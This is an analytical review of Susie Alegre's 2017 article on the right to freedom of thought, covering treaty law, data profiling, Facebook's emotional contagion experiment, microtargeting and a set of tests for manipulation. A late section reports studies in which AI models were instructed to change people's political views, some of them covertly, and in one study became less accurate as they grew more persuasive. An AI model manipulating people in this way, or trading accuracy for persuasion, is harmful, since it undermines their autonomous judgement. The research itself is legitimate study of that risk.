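# Susie Alegre's "Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century" (2017)

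## The article and the neglected right it takes up

*Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century*, by Susie Alegre, is a short legal article about the human right to freedom of thought and the threat that digital technology poses to it. It appeared in 2017 in the *European Human Rights Law Review* (issue 3, pages 221 to 233) under the heading "Opinion". The label fits. Alegre wrote it as a practising barrister, at the time an associate tenant of Doughty Street Chambers in London, and she cites newspapers and Facebook announcements as readily as treaties. She does not analyse legal doctrine at length, and there was little doctrine on this right in 2017.

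The idea for the article came from news coverage of Cambridge Analytica that Alegre read in January 2017. The data firm advertised "behavioural microtargeting", which meant using personal data to infer people's psychological traits and tailoring messages to those traits. Press reports linked the technique to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In *Inside Your Head*, a later account of the work, Alegre (2021) recalled thinking that freedom of thought was at stake, not only privacy. Alegre searched for cases and scholarship on that right in the digital age and found "almost nothing". The article's first footnote gives two examples of such work, a 2014 paper on "crimes against minds" by Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel and a 2012 speech by the law professor Eben Moglen. Scholarship was still scarce in 2024, when Benziger (2024), in *The Right to Freedom of Thought under the European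 Convention*, counted only two articles that deal directly with freedom of thought under that treaty, one from 2012 and one from 2021.

Freedom of thought is among the few rights that no government may limit for any reason, but Alegre argues that courts and legislators have never worked out what it forbids, perhaps because they assumed that nobody could reach inside another person's mind. She argues that this assumption no longer holds because companies and states can infer what people think from the data they leave behind, influence their thoughts, and penalize them for those thoughts. In her view, the existing right is enough to deal with this if the law defines what counts as an interference and obliges states to prevent it, including when a private company is responsible.

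### Holding a thought and manifesting it

The two treaties that matter here are the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Convention binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it. The Covenant is a United Nations treaty overseen by a committee of experts, the Human Rights Committee. Article 9 of the Convention begins, "Everyone has the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion", and Article 18 of the Covenant opens in almost the same way. Both articles also protect the freedom to manifest a religion or belief in worship, teaching, practice and observance. Article 18 also forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a belief.

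The first draft of Article 9 of the Convention covered only religious belief, practice and teaching. Benziger recounts that freedom of thought and freedom of conscience were added when Pierre-Henri Teitgen proposed copying the wording of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Teitgen had in mind confessions imposed for reasons of state, and police methods that rob a suspect of control over "his intellectual faculties". Alegre does not use this history, though it supports the argument, because the drafters were already worried about techniques for acting on the mind.

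Both articles treat holding a belief differently from manifesting it. Lawyers call the inner space where a person holds unexpressed thoughts and beliefs the *forum internum*. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), which the Court's Registry prepares and which does not bind the judges, describes the right to hold a belief as "absolute and unconditional". A state may not dictate what people believe or coerce them into changing their minds. Because manifesting a belief can affect other people, the drafters made that freedom a qualified right, which the state may limit by law where necessary in a democratic society for public safety, public order, health, morals or the rights of others. Article 9 contains no similar right to manifest a thought. Once somebody voices a thought, it becomes expression, which is covered by a separate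 qualified right in Article 10. Roberts (2019), in *Reconceptualising the Place of the Forum Internum and Forum Externum*, challenges the idea that Article 9 neatly places an absolute inner sphere above a qualified outer one.

The main authority on Article 18 of the Covenant is General Comment 22, which the Human Rights Committee issued in 1993 and Alegre quotes at length. In paragraph 1, the Committee interpreted the right as covering "freedom of thoughts on all matters", gave thought and conscience the same protection as religion, and noted that states may not suspend Article 18 even in a public emergency. In paragraph 3, it distinguished the inner freedom from the freedom to manifest religion or belief, ruled out "any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience, and said that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

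Alegre too readily follows Council of Europe guidance in describing the Convention right as "absolute and non-derogable", meaning that a state can neither justify an interference nor suspend the right in an emergency. Benziger points out that Article 9 is not among the rights that Article 15 of the Convention protects from suspension. Benziger thinks the omission may have been an oversight and doubts that it has much practical effect, since it is hard to see how restricting anyone's inner freedom would help a government control an emergency.

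An invented case helps show what absolute protection changes. Suppose a health ministry buys data on what people read and "like" online, uses it to work out who is afraid of vaccines and why, and sends each of them a message designed to play on that particular fear. Under Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life, the ministry has almost certainly interfered with privacy. But it can then defend the programme, which may well be lawful if a clear law authorised it, its aim was to protect health, and it went no further than necessary. The judges would consider what safeguards were in place and whether an ordinary leaflet would have worked as well.

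Freedom of thought has no second stage at which the ministry could justify an interference. If the messages interfere with the *forum internum*, the ministry has broken the law, however many lives it saved and however carefully it handled the data. Otherwise, the inner freedom does not protect the recipients. The outcome depends on where the threshold for interference lies, and Alegre concedes that this "is becoming less and less clear".

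Because states may limit privacy and free expression, legislators and courts have had to work out when, and have developed detailed rules. Freedom of thought has no exceptions, so they had no such limits to define. Alegre suggests that, paradoxically, the right's strength "has led us to ignore" the threats to it. For example, the Council of Europe's guide to human rights for internet users did not mention freedom of thought.

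The gap is real, but the right's absoluteness cannot fully explain it, because the prohibition of torture is also absolute and the courts have defined it. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) draw this comparison in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, noting that judges have settled on a level of seriousness that ill-treatment must reach before the ban applies. The belief that thoughts were out of reach, which Alegre also mentions, probably explains more, as does the Strasbourg judges' tendency to decide such complaints under other articles. Benziger gives the example of *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), in which the Court found the detention of sect members for "de-programming" unlawful and saw no need to examine Article 9 separately.

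### What counts as a thought

Neither treaty defines "thought". Alegre reads the word broadly, so that the right could cover a decision about what colour socks to wear, a feeling about Monday mornings and an opinion on capital punishment. Thoughts about what to buy would then be as inviolable as thoughts about how to vote. The Committee's phrase "all matters" supports this reading. But Alegre admits it is unclear what a state would have to do to protect someone's freedom to think about socks, as opposed to wearing or talking about them.

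The Strasbourg case law on beliefs is much more demanding. In *Campbell and Cosans v United Kingdom* (1982), which Alegre cites as *Campbell*, the Court required beliefs to have "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance" and to concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life. Pacifism and secularism have passed this test. Pastafarianism, the parody religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, failed it in 2021, and a trivial preference would clearly fail too. Alegre argues that the test applies to beliefs and that "thought itself is different". The Registry makes no such exception in the European Court of Human Rights' guide and states that any conviction must reach this level to benefit from "freedom of thought, conscience and religion".

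Alegre contrasts *Campbell* with a decision of the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to screen applications before they reached the Court. In *Salonen v. Finland* (1997), two parents wanted to call their daughter Ainut Vain Marjaana, "The One and Only Marjaana". The Finnish authorities accepted Marjaana but refused the rest as incompatible with Finnish naming practice. The parents complained that this violated, among other things, their freedom of thought. The Commission observed that the concept of thought is comprehensive and that the parents' wish "can be deemed as a thought in the sense of Article 9". Alegre takes this as a sign that the right covers all kinds of thought, "whether trivial or profound".

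The article does not mention that the Commission unanimously declared the parents' application inadmissible. The Commission accepted that their wish was a thought, but decided that choosing the name did not manifest a belief, because the name expressed no "coherent view on fundamental problems". The parents remained free to register another name and use their favourite at home. Under Article 8, the Commission weighed their interest against society's interest in sparing children awkward names, and again found for Finland. The Registry's guide now lists the case among those in which the Convention bodies refused the protection of Article 9.

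*Salonen* therefore supports Alegre's argument less than a reader of the article would suppose, though it does not contradict her. The parents had announced their wish themselves and wanted the state to act on it. Nobody in Finland had tried to discover it secretly or to change it. The decision is authority for a broad notion of thought, but it does not settle what the state may not do to a person's thoughts.

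Some scholars interpret "thought" narrowly. Ligthart and colleagues collect three such readings, all older than the technology that concerns Alegre. For Partsch (1981), "thought" means political and social thought. De Jong (2000) takes it to refer mainly to views that shape how a person lives, for instance on philosophy, politics or science. Evans (1997) equates thought with conscience, out of concern that an absolute right covering every mental state might prohibit advertising and many other everyday ways of changing people's minds. The drafters of the Covenant had noticed the same problem and shared the understanding that the right should not cover ordinary persuasion.

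These readings are hard to reconcile with "all matters" in General Comment 22, but the concern behind them is serious. A right that covers every thought and allows no exceptions will restrict advertisers, and perhaps persuasive friends, unless it is limited in some other way. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that the importance of the mental state could be one factor, so that political preferences or sexual orientation might receive absolute protection while preferences about socks and fruit are covered by a weaker right. But a company that may freely collect trivial preferences can use them to infer the important ones, as profiling does. For Alegre's purposes, it makes more sense to define "thought" broadly and interference narrowly, which is also roughly how *Salonen* was decided.

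### The Strasbourg cases since 2017

In 2017 Alegre described the European Court of Human Rights' case law on Article 9 as "sparse" and wrote that none of it dealt directly with freedom of thought. "Sparse" is still accurate for freedom of thought, though it was never accurate for Article 9 as a whole, on which the Registry's guide now runs to 117 pages, most of them about religion. Benziger found no case in which freedom of thought was the core of the claim, and *Salonen* was the only decision to address what a thought is. *The Right to Freedom of Thought in the United Kingdom* (2025), a chapter in the same Cambridge handbook as Benziger's, also starts from the absence of guidance from Strasbourg. In late November 2026 the newest cases on the Court's *Article 9* page concerned vegan meals, tax benefits for Jehovah's Witnesses in Italy and a Bulgarian ban on religious propaganda in people's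 homes.

Two judgments do mention freedom of thought. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), parents objected to compulsory vaccination on non-religious grounds. The Court said that "freedom of thought and conscience" might therefore be at stake, but held that the parents' views did not meet the *Campbell* standard. Benziger reads the remark as a sign that the Court may be growing more willing to treat freedom of thought as a distinct right.

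The vegan case, the European Court of Human Rights' *G.K. and A.S. v. Switzerland* (2026), went further. A prisoner awaiting trial and an involuntary psychiatric patient had asked for fully vegan food and received letters in reply. Swiss courts would not treat those letters as decisions open to appeal. On 16 July 2026 the Court found a violation of Article 9 under the heading of freedom of thought and conscience. The ruling is narrow, as Mélanie Levy explained in Verfassungsblog's *Recognition Without a Meal* (2026), because it faulted Switzerland for never examining the requests properly and did not decide that anyone was entitled to a vegan meal. The judgment was not yet final when Levy wrote in August. It adds very little on the meaning of thought. The Court noted that neither the Convention nor its own case law defines the term, applied the *Campbell* test to veganism, and treated the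 diet as a practice that followed from a belief. Nobody had tried to read the applicants' minds or change them, so the Court did not have to decide whether such an attempt would breach Article 9.

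## The three protections and the technologies said to threaten them

Neither treaty defines what counts as interfering with freedom of thought, so Alegre uses three rights listed in B. Vermeulen's 2006 commentary on Article 9. They are the rights not to reveal one's thoughts or opinions, not to have them manipulated, and not to be penalised for them. McCarthy-Jones later organised a longer study of freedom of thought, *The Autonomous Mind* (2019), under the same headings, but noted that the commentary is not binding. Alegre illustrates each protection with technologies and policies then in the news, and some of these examples support the argument much better than others.

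### Revealing thoughts

The Human Rights Committee says people must not be compelled to reveal their thoughts. Alegre's concern goes beyond interrogation, to companies that may extract people's thoughts from their data "without our knowledge or understanding". The main example is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), a study of Facebook "likes" by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. Its 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and gave the researchers access to their likes. The questionnaire scored them for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the researchers worked out which likes went with which scores. People who liked Salvador Dalí or meditation, for instance, tended to score high in openness.

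Friends and relatives then rated some of the volunteers on a shorter, ten-item questionnaire. The computer's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for Facebook friends' ratings (1 would be a perfect match). According to the University of Cambridge's press release on the study, *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed ten likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend, 150 to do better than a parent or sibling, and 300 to do better than a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes.

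Alegre goes well beyond these results when she writes that machines learn from us to know our thoughts "more completely than we understand them ourselves". The study could hardly have shown that, because the researchers measured accuracy mainly against what the volunteers had said about themselves. The computer's judgements did predict some outcomes better than the volunteers' own scores did, from a group that included substance use and political attitudes. But a correlation of 0.56 leaves more than two-thirds of the variation in personality scores unexplained.

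Such an inference probably doesn't "reveal" a thought at all. A personality trait is a lasting tendency, so a high score for openness doesn't show what a person is thinking. Two people with identical likes will receive identical scores whatever is on their minds. An inference about someone's politics or sexual orientation comes closer, since it concerns something definite that the person may have chosen to keep quiet about. Even then, the company is guessing and may be wrong.

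People also guess at one another's thoughts all the time, and nobody considers this a violation of human rights. McCarthy-Jones suggests that guessing by technology is different because it overwhelms the defences people have evolved for hiding their thoughts, which gives the technology's owner improper power over them. It may also be partly coercive, because it is hard to live without the internet. These are good reasons to restrict profiling, but they do not show that a person whose thoughts are guessed has disclosed them.

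The argument is stronger for material that is closer to thinking than a like is. McCarthy-Jones proposes that the right should cover internet searches and diaries because people now do part of their thinking in them. On this view, a company that read someone's search history would be looking at their thoughts directly. McCarthy-Jones cites a study by Marthews and Tucker, who found that searches for terms likely to get a person into trouble with the government fell by 10% after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in June 2013. Alegre quotes a remark by Eben Moglen that would fit this proposal, "They own the search box and we put our dreams in it," but does not make the proposal herself.

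Alegre argues that users' consent to data collection is not informed, because the terms are long, hard to understand and "not designed to be read", and because companies keep finding new uses for the data. People also increasingly have to hand over data to get basic services. She therefore wants users to be able to opt in or out of algorithms that monitor and interpret what they do. Her criticism is convincing, but it concerns data protection as much as freedom of thought, and would apply equally to data that reveals nothing about what people think. She is less careful when she lists conversations near mobile devices among the things that companies record and analyse, because her source is a newspaper story in which a professor suggested that Facebook was listening.

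In April 2017, shortly before the article appeared, Facebook announced a plan for a brain-computer interface that looked like a more literal form of mind-reading. According to Facebook's *F8 2017* (2017), wearable sensors would let people type 100 words per minute "straight from your brain", five times as fast as on a smartphone. The company said this "isn't about decoding your random thoughts" and that the system would pick up only words a person had already decided to share. Alegre doubted that anyone could guarantee that limit.

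Facebook never released the product. It explained in *BCI milestone* (July 2021) that it was no longer pursuing a silent speech interface of this kind. It turned to wristbands that detect the nerve signals for hand movements.

Brain-decoding research continued at the company, which is now called Meta. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 Spanish speakers memorised short sentences and typed them while sensors outside the skull recorded their brain activity. With magnetic scans, the system got 29% of characters wrong on average, and 18% for the best participant. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery* reports accuracy of up to 78% for a second version. Progress has been rapid, but nobody could use the method on an unsuspecting person. The volunteers in the magnetic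 scans had their heads inside a helmet-like scanner, and the system decoded the half-second around each keystroke.

### Manipulating thoughts

The second protection raises the problem of telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion, which Alegre calls the "fundamental question" and leaves open. Her first example is an experiment Facebook ran on its own users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported on 689,003 people whose news feeds Facebook had altered for a week in January 2012. Alegre's article says that Facebook published the results in 2012, but the paper appeared in June 2014.

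Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Facebook then showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar proportion of posts at random. When it hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small effect in the opposite direction. The effect sizes ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 on Cohen's *d*, a standard measure on which researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

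Alegre takes the experiment as proof that Facebook could alter people's emotional state. The evidence is weaker than that, because the researchers counted words and did not measure feelings, and people who see gloomy posts may write less cheerfully without feeling worse. Kramer and colleagues argued that mimicry could not fully explain the results, because hiding negative posts also made people use more positive words. They also noted that on a network of Facebook's size, even the smallest effect they found would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

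The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After complaints, Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern*, which warned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent or let people opt out. Alegre thinks better consent forms would not solve the problem, and that the experiment should arguably never have taken place. But Facebook selects posts for everybody, every day, with an algorithm that it constantly adjusts. If a change of one word in a thousand interferes with the *forum internum*, it is hard to see how any ranked feed could be lawful. The experiment differed from this routine mainly in that Facebook selected posts by their emotional content.

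Behavioural microtargeting, the service Cambridge Analytica advertised, combines this kind of influence with the profiling in the likes study. A firm uses questionnaire answers from some people to learn which data go with which traits. It then estimates the traits of many others who never answered one, and sends them messages written for their supposed temperament. An anxious voter might get an advertisement about burglary, and a more sociable one an invitation to a rally. Microtargeting beats ordinary advertising only if the estimates are good enough and the tailored message works better on those people than the best general one would.

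Besides Trump's campaign, Alegre mentions reports that Leave.EU used the technique in Britain's referendum on EU membership. She grants that the technique's effectiveness "has been questioned", but replies that the attempt may itself be unlawful. She argues that secretly trying to get at people's thoughts to change their votes is an attempted interference "on a grand scale", and that the law should not wait until somebody succeeds. She cites no case in which a court found that a failed attempt breached freedom of thought. Her argument is stronger against the profiling than against the persuasion, because the firm has already inferred the voter's traits by the time an advertisement fails.

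Two years later McCarthy-Jones judged that microtargeting probably has little effect on people's political views and more on whether they vote, which could still decide a close election. *Data-Driven Computational Social Network Science*, a survey of research on online networks, cites some evidence that targeting people by personality can affect what they buy.

The last example is the British government's Behavioural Insights Team, or "Nudge Unit", which uses behavioural science to steer people's decisions on health, the environment and money. Alegre accepts that the unit means well. But a good purpose cannot excuse interference with an absolute right, so any technology "designed to manipulate the way we think or feel" would arguably be forbidden. This claim is hard to assess because Alegre names no particular nudge. McCarthy-Jones mentions schemes to get people to join organ donor registers,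 eat more fruit and pay their taxes. A tax reminder letter gives people something to think about, whereas a scheme that enrols them as donors unless they object may work because they never think about it. It is unclear whether such a scheme manipulates their thinking or merely bypasses it.

### Penalising thoughts

In late 2016 the insurer Admiral planned to set young drivers' premiums partly by analysing their Facebook posts and likes. Short, concise sentences, lists and plans to meet at a specific time and place would count as signs of conscientiousness. Frequent exclamation marks, or "always" and "never" rather than "maybe", could suggest overconfidence. Facebook blocked the app under its privacy policy. Admiral had promoted the scheme as a way to reduce premiums, but Alegre points out that some drivers would have paid more because of what the company concluded about their personality.

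The example shows that a business was ready to set prices by inferred character. The price would less clearly have been a penalty for a thought, because using exclamation marks is not an opinion. Wrong inferences would also do harm, since a careful driver with an excitable writing style would pay for a trait that he or she does not have. This seems at least as unfair as charging someone on the basis of an accurate judgement.

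Admiral could have argued that it was judging what people did, since writing a post is an act. American courts considered the same distinction in a case McCarthy-Jones recounts. A convicted sex offender, "John Doe", went to a park in Lafayette, Indiana, had sexual thoughts about the children there, and left without approaching them. When the city learned of this, it banned him from all its parks. A panel of three appeal judges struck down the ban as punishment for "pure thought", but the full court restored it, reasoning that the city had acted because of what Doe did. If visiting a park counts as conduct in such a case, writing a Facebook post probably does too.

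Alegre's other example is Prevent, the part of British counter-terrorism policy that aims to stop people from being drawn into terrorism. Alegre writes that it rests partly on the assumption that officials can spot potential extremists and "change the way they think" before they do any harm. In some ways this is the best example, because it involves a state, concerns political and religious opinions, and touches all three protections. Officials try to discover a person's views, then to change them, and may treat the person differently in the meantime. But Alegre gives it a single sentence, and the footnote cites a newspaper report about a different policy, a police officer's call to intern people believed to hold extremist views, which would be a far clearer penalty for holding an opinion.

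### The precautionary principle

Most of these examples concern plans, small effects or things that might happen later. Because the evidence is thin, Alegre turns to the precautionary principle, a rule familiar from environmental law. She quotes the definition drawn up by UNESCO and its advisory commission on the ethics of science, which calls for action against "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain". Her footnote attributes the passage to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, evidently by mistake. McCarthy-Jones, who follows Alegre in applying the principle, cites the commission as the source.

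The definition includes harm imposed "without adequate consideration of the human rights of those affected". Alegre concludes that technology that can interfere with freedom of thought falls "clearly" within it. This is slightly circular, because the article has not settled whether a news feed or a nudge interferes with freedom of thought.

The definition of the precautionary principle includes conditions that Alegre quotes but does not apply. Scientific analysis must support the claim that the harm is plausible, and it must continue so that governments can review their measures. Precautions must be proportional to the possible harm, and governments must consider both their good and bad effects. A state cannot justify interfering with an absolute right by weighing such effects, but it can weigh them when deciding how to protect people from companies, for example when choosing between a labelling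 rule and a ban. The principle therefore gives Alegre a reason to regulate early, but it cannot establish that a particular practice already violates the right.

### Experiments on political persuasion since 2017

Researchers have since tested the claim that messages become much more persuasive when the sender knows about the recipient, and most of the results don't support it. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review, concludes that tailored messages rarely do better than the single message that works best on everyone. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored messages using up to nine facts about each reader. On average, these messages were no more effective than a well-written general one.

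The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, most of which had instructions to change the person's mind. Giving the model personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. The personal information consisted of people's existing views, their reasons, and details such as age and party, so the experiment did not test Cambridge Analytica's method of targeting personality. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some studies using psychological information have found an effect, although part of that evidence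 comes from asking people how persuasive a message seemed, without checking whether anyone's beliefs had changed.

AI has nevertheless become very good at changing minds without psychological profiles. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, and more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters across 18,978 conversations. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The AI's advantage came largely from producing more information faster, and coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take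 political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

Alegre was right that machines would soon be able to influence political opinion, but in these experiments they did it by arguing openly. An absolute right against manipulation is hard to apply to someone who offers arguments and evidence. It would be easier to apply where the evidence is false, and Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the methods which made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

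Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to what Alegre feared. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise found no evidence that the large effects seen in research settings occur outside them. However, one percentage point could decide a close election, and Kalla's experiment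 covered only one policy.

Personal data can also shape the political information a chatbot gives when nobody has told it to persuade. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the midterm elections, with the memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, the answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's party, mainly through what they emphasised. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and they did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

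## Whether an absolute right can govern persuasion, and whether new rights are needed

Experiments can measure how far a message changes people's minds, but not whether the sender had any right to send it. On that question Alegre makes a bold claim, which rests on three premises:

1. Freedom of thought is absolute, so nothing can justify interfering with it.
2. It includes a right not to have one's thoughts manipulated.
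3. Technology designed to change how people think or feel manipulates them.
4. Such technology is therefore impermissible, however good its purpose.

This version is blunter than the original. Alegre put "arguably" in front of the conclusion, wrote "designed to manipulate" where the third premise has "designed to change", and left lawmakers to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation. But without something like the third premise, the argument applies only to technology already shown to be manipulative. Alegre evidently wanted it to apply more widely, because she warns in the next sentence of "significant implications for marketers and advertisers".

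### Whether the right forbids manipulation

In *Enslaving Minds*, Ligthart (2025) doubts that freedom of thought contains a right against manipulation as such. Commentators on the treaties usually write of impermissible influence or interference, and their standard example is coercion. Ligthart complains that Alegre and McCarthy-Jones cite these commentators and then switch to the word "manipulation" without explaining why. This does not quite settle what Alegre's source said, because Alegre cited page 752 of Vermeulen's 2006 commentary and Ligthart paraphrases a 2018 edition, which Vermeulen wrote with a co-author.

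The choice of word matters because "impermissible influence" leaves open which influences are forbidden, while "manipulation" suggests that a whole class of them is. The Human Rights Committee's decision in *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003) gives Alegre some support. A South Korean prison had offered a political prisoner better treatment and a better chance of parole in return for an oath to obey the law. The Committee held that this scheme was coercive and aimed to change the prisoner's political opinions. According to Rollnert-Liern (2026), in *Reconfigurando la libertad de pensamiento ante el impacto de las neurotecnologías*, Christoph Bublitz thinks "manipulation" describes the case better because the prison created psychological weaknesses and exploited them. The decision is still weak authority against an advertiser, whom people can ignore, because a prison controls almost every part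 of an inmate's life.

The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction for missionaries in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), accepting that believers may discuss their faith with others but may not exert "improper pressure on people in distress or in need". Ligthart and colleagues suggest that such cases could guide the law on freedom of thought. Together with *Kang*, these cases make it likely that the right protects against some manipulation, but they do not show that it protects against all manipulation.

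### Whether changing minds is manipulation

The third premise is the weakest. When the Covenant's drafters discussed coercion, they reasoned that the term "should not be construed as applying to moral or intellectual persuasion". This passage appears in Shaheed (2021), *Freedom of thought*, the fullest official study of the right, which he wrote for the UN General Assembly as Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. Shaheed points out that people constantly influence one another's thoughts, as when parents coax their children into eating healthily. If intending to change someone's mind were enough to violate the right, advertising would be banned, as Evans fears, and so would this kind of coaxing.

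Most definitions of manipulation require more than an attempt to change someone's mind. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. A party's advertisement that names its sender and gives accurate crime figures is meant to change minds, but it need not be covert or exploit any weakness. Concealment alone doesn't seem enough to violate human rights either. A shop that plays slow music to make customers linger influences them without their noticing, but hardly anyone would call this a human rights violation.

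### Whether the ban can be absolute

Philosophers generally regard manipulation as a wrong that a good enough reason can outweigh. For example, a police negotiator who flatters a gunman into releasing hostages manipulates the gunman, but most people would be glad of it. Ligthart concludes that absolute protection against such a wrong is "conceptually untenable".

That goes too far. Some philosophers think torture could be justified in an extreme emergency, yet the legal ban has no exceptions, partly because officials allowed to make exceptions will make too many. A legislature could ban manipulation without exceptions for the same reason. But the comparison gives Alegre only limited support, because torture is always grave, while manipulation is often trivial. Such a ban makes sense only for serious cases, so someone still has to identify them.

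Psychiatry poses a harder problem, which Ligthart and colleagues discuss at length. Doctors sometimes give antipsychotic drugs without consent to change what a patient thinks, such as a belief that the neighbours are plotting murder. If the right protects every thought absolutely, this is unlawful, although the Human Rights Committee accepts such treatment as a last resort to prevent serious harm. Some patients experience psychosis as a foreign force that has seized their minds, and for them treatment may restore freedom of thought.

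Bublitz, one of the right's most persistent advocates, would allow an exception for treating patients who cannot decide for themselves. The treatment must aim to improve their ability to think, serve their medical interests, do more good than harm and be the least invasive option. It must not serve other government aims or instil moral or political values. The rule is sensible, but it makes the lawfulness of an interference depend on its purpose, which Alegre's conclusion rules out.

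### Tests for impermissible influence

Several scholars have tried to narrow the ban while keeping it absolute. Shaheed describes four possible attributes of the right. Three match Alegre's list, except that Shaheed writes of "impermissible alteration" where Alegre writes of manipulation. The fourth is an enabling environment for free thought, which might include access to information. Shaheed admits that it is unclear what this would require of states, and reports a fear that governments could use such a duty to excuse propaganda.

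The phrase "impermissible alteration" avoids condemning all influence, but it is circular because "impermissible" presupposes a way to tell which influence is allowed. Shaheed distinguishes three categories. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification directly changes the brain's chemistry or function without free and informed consent. Manipulation controls people through their psychological processes. Shaheed suggests identifying manipulation by asking whether the person consented, whether the influence was concealed, whether the influencer held much greater power, and whether the influencer intended or caused harm. Some commentators treat harm only as an aggravating factor. The list is open-ended, and the weight of each factor may vary. For example, unequal power might matter most when a platform filters what children see, and harm when a parent influences a child.

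Keese and Leiser (2025), in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*, set a higher threshold, under which online manipulation interferes with freedom of thought only when it affects a person's mental autonomy "in a sufficiently global manner". They ask whether the influence or its source was hidden, whether the target was vulnerable or at a disadvantage in power or information, and whether the influence was aimed at a serious and coherent thought or at mental processes central to autonomy. They also ask how often it occurred and how long it lasted. They give consent less weight than Shaheed does because people online rarely have a chance to consent meaningfully.

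Istace's 2025 proposal, which Ligthart summarises, shifts the focus from manipulation to the "undue mind intervention", in which one person intentionally undermines another's mental autonomy by "bypassing, distorting, or disarming" the abilities it depends on. The term covers both secretly administered drugs and deceptive messages. Istace would reserve absolute protection for cases where the intervention profoundly affects fundamental interests, such as by interfering with political opinions or sexual orientation.

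Ligthart looks instead at what the influencer does, and draws on the law on slavery. International law forbids slavery absolutely, and exploitation is central to that ban. According to the legal scholar Marija Jovanovic, exploitation is most severe when someone abuses a person's vulnerability, gains excessively at that person's expense, and does so over a period of time. Applied to the mind, these conditions might cover a game whose designers make it addictive and profit while its players lose their money and health. The players' consent would be no defence, just as nobody can validly agree to be a slave.

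Ligthart presents this as an exploration and acknowledges its difficulties. A single dose of a drug that made someone fall in love with a chosen person would not meet the duration condition, yet it looks like a clear violation. So it may be better to treat duration as something that makes an interference worse.

### One advertisement under four tests

Suppose a political party infers from browsing data that a voter is anxious. For six weeks before an election, it shows the voter frightening advertisements about burglary. The advertisements carry the party's name, but nothing reveals that the party chose them for anxious people.

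Most of Shaheed's factors point towards manipulation here. The voter accepted a platform's terms but never knowingly agreed to be persuaded this way, and can see who sent the message but not the method behind it. The party knows far more about the voter than the voter knows about the party, though it cannot block rival messages, and harm would be difficult to prove. Shaheed gives no rule for combining the factors, so two careful judges could disagree.

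Most of the answers to Keese and Leiser's questions also count against the party, since a political opinion is serious enough and six weeks is a long time. But the small advantage of tailored messages in most experiments suggests that the campaign usually would not affect the voter's autonomy globally.

For Istace, much would depend on the content. Accurate local burglary figures give the voter something to reason about, even if the party chose them cynically, whereas invented figures distort the voter's reasoning. A campaign of invented figures could fall under the absolute prohibition because it targets a political opinion.

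The exploitation test is the hardest to apply because there is no obvious way to decide whether the party's gain is excessive. Anxiety is a vulnerability and the campaign is sustained, but the party gains at most one vote and the voter loses some peace of mind.

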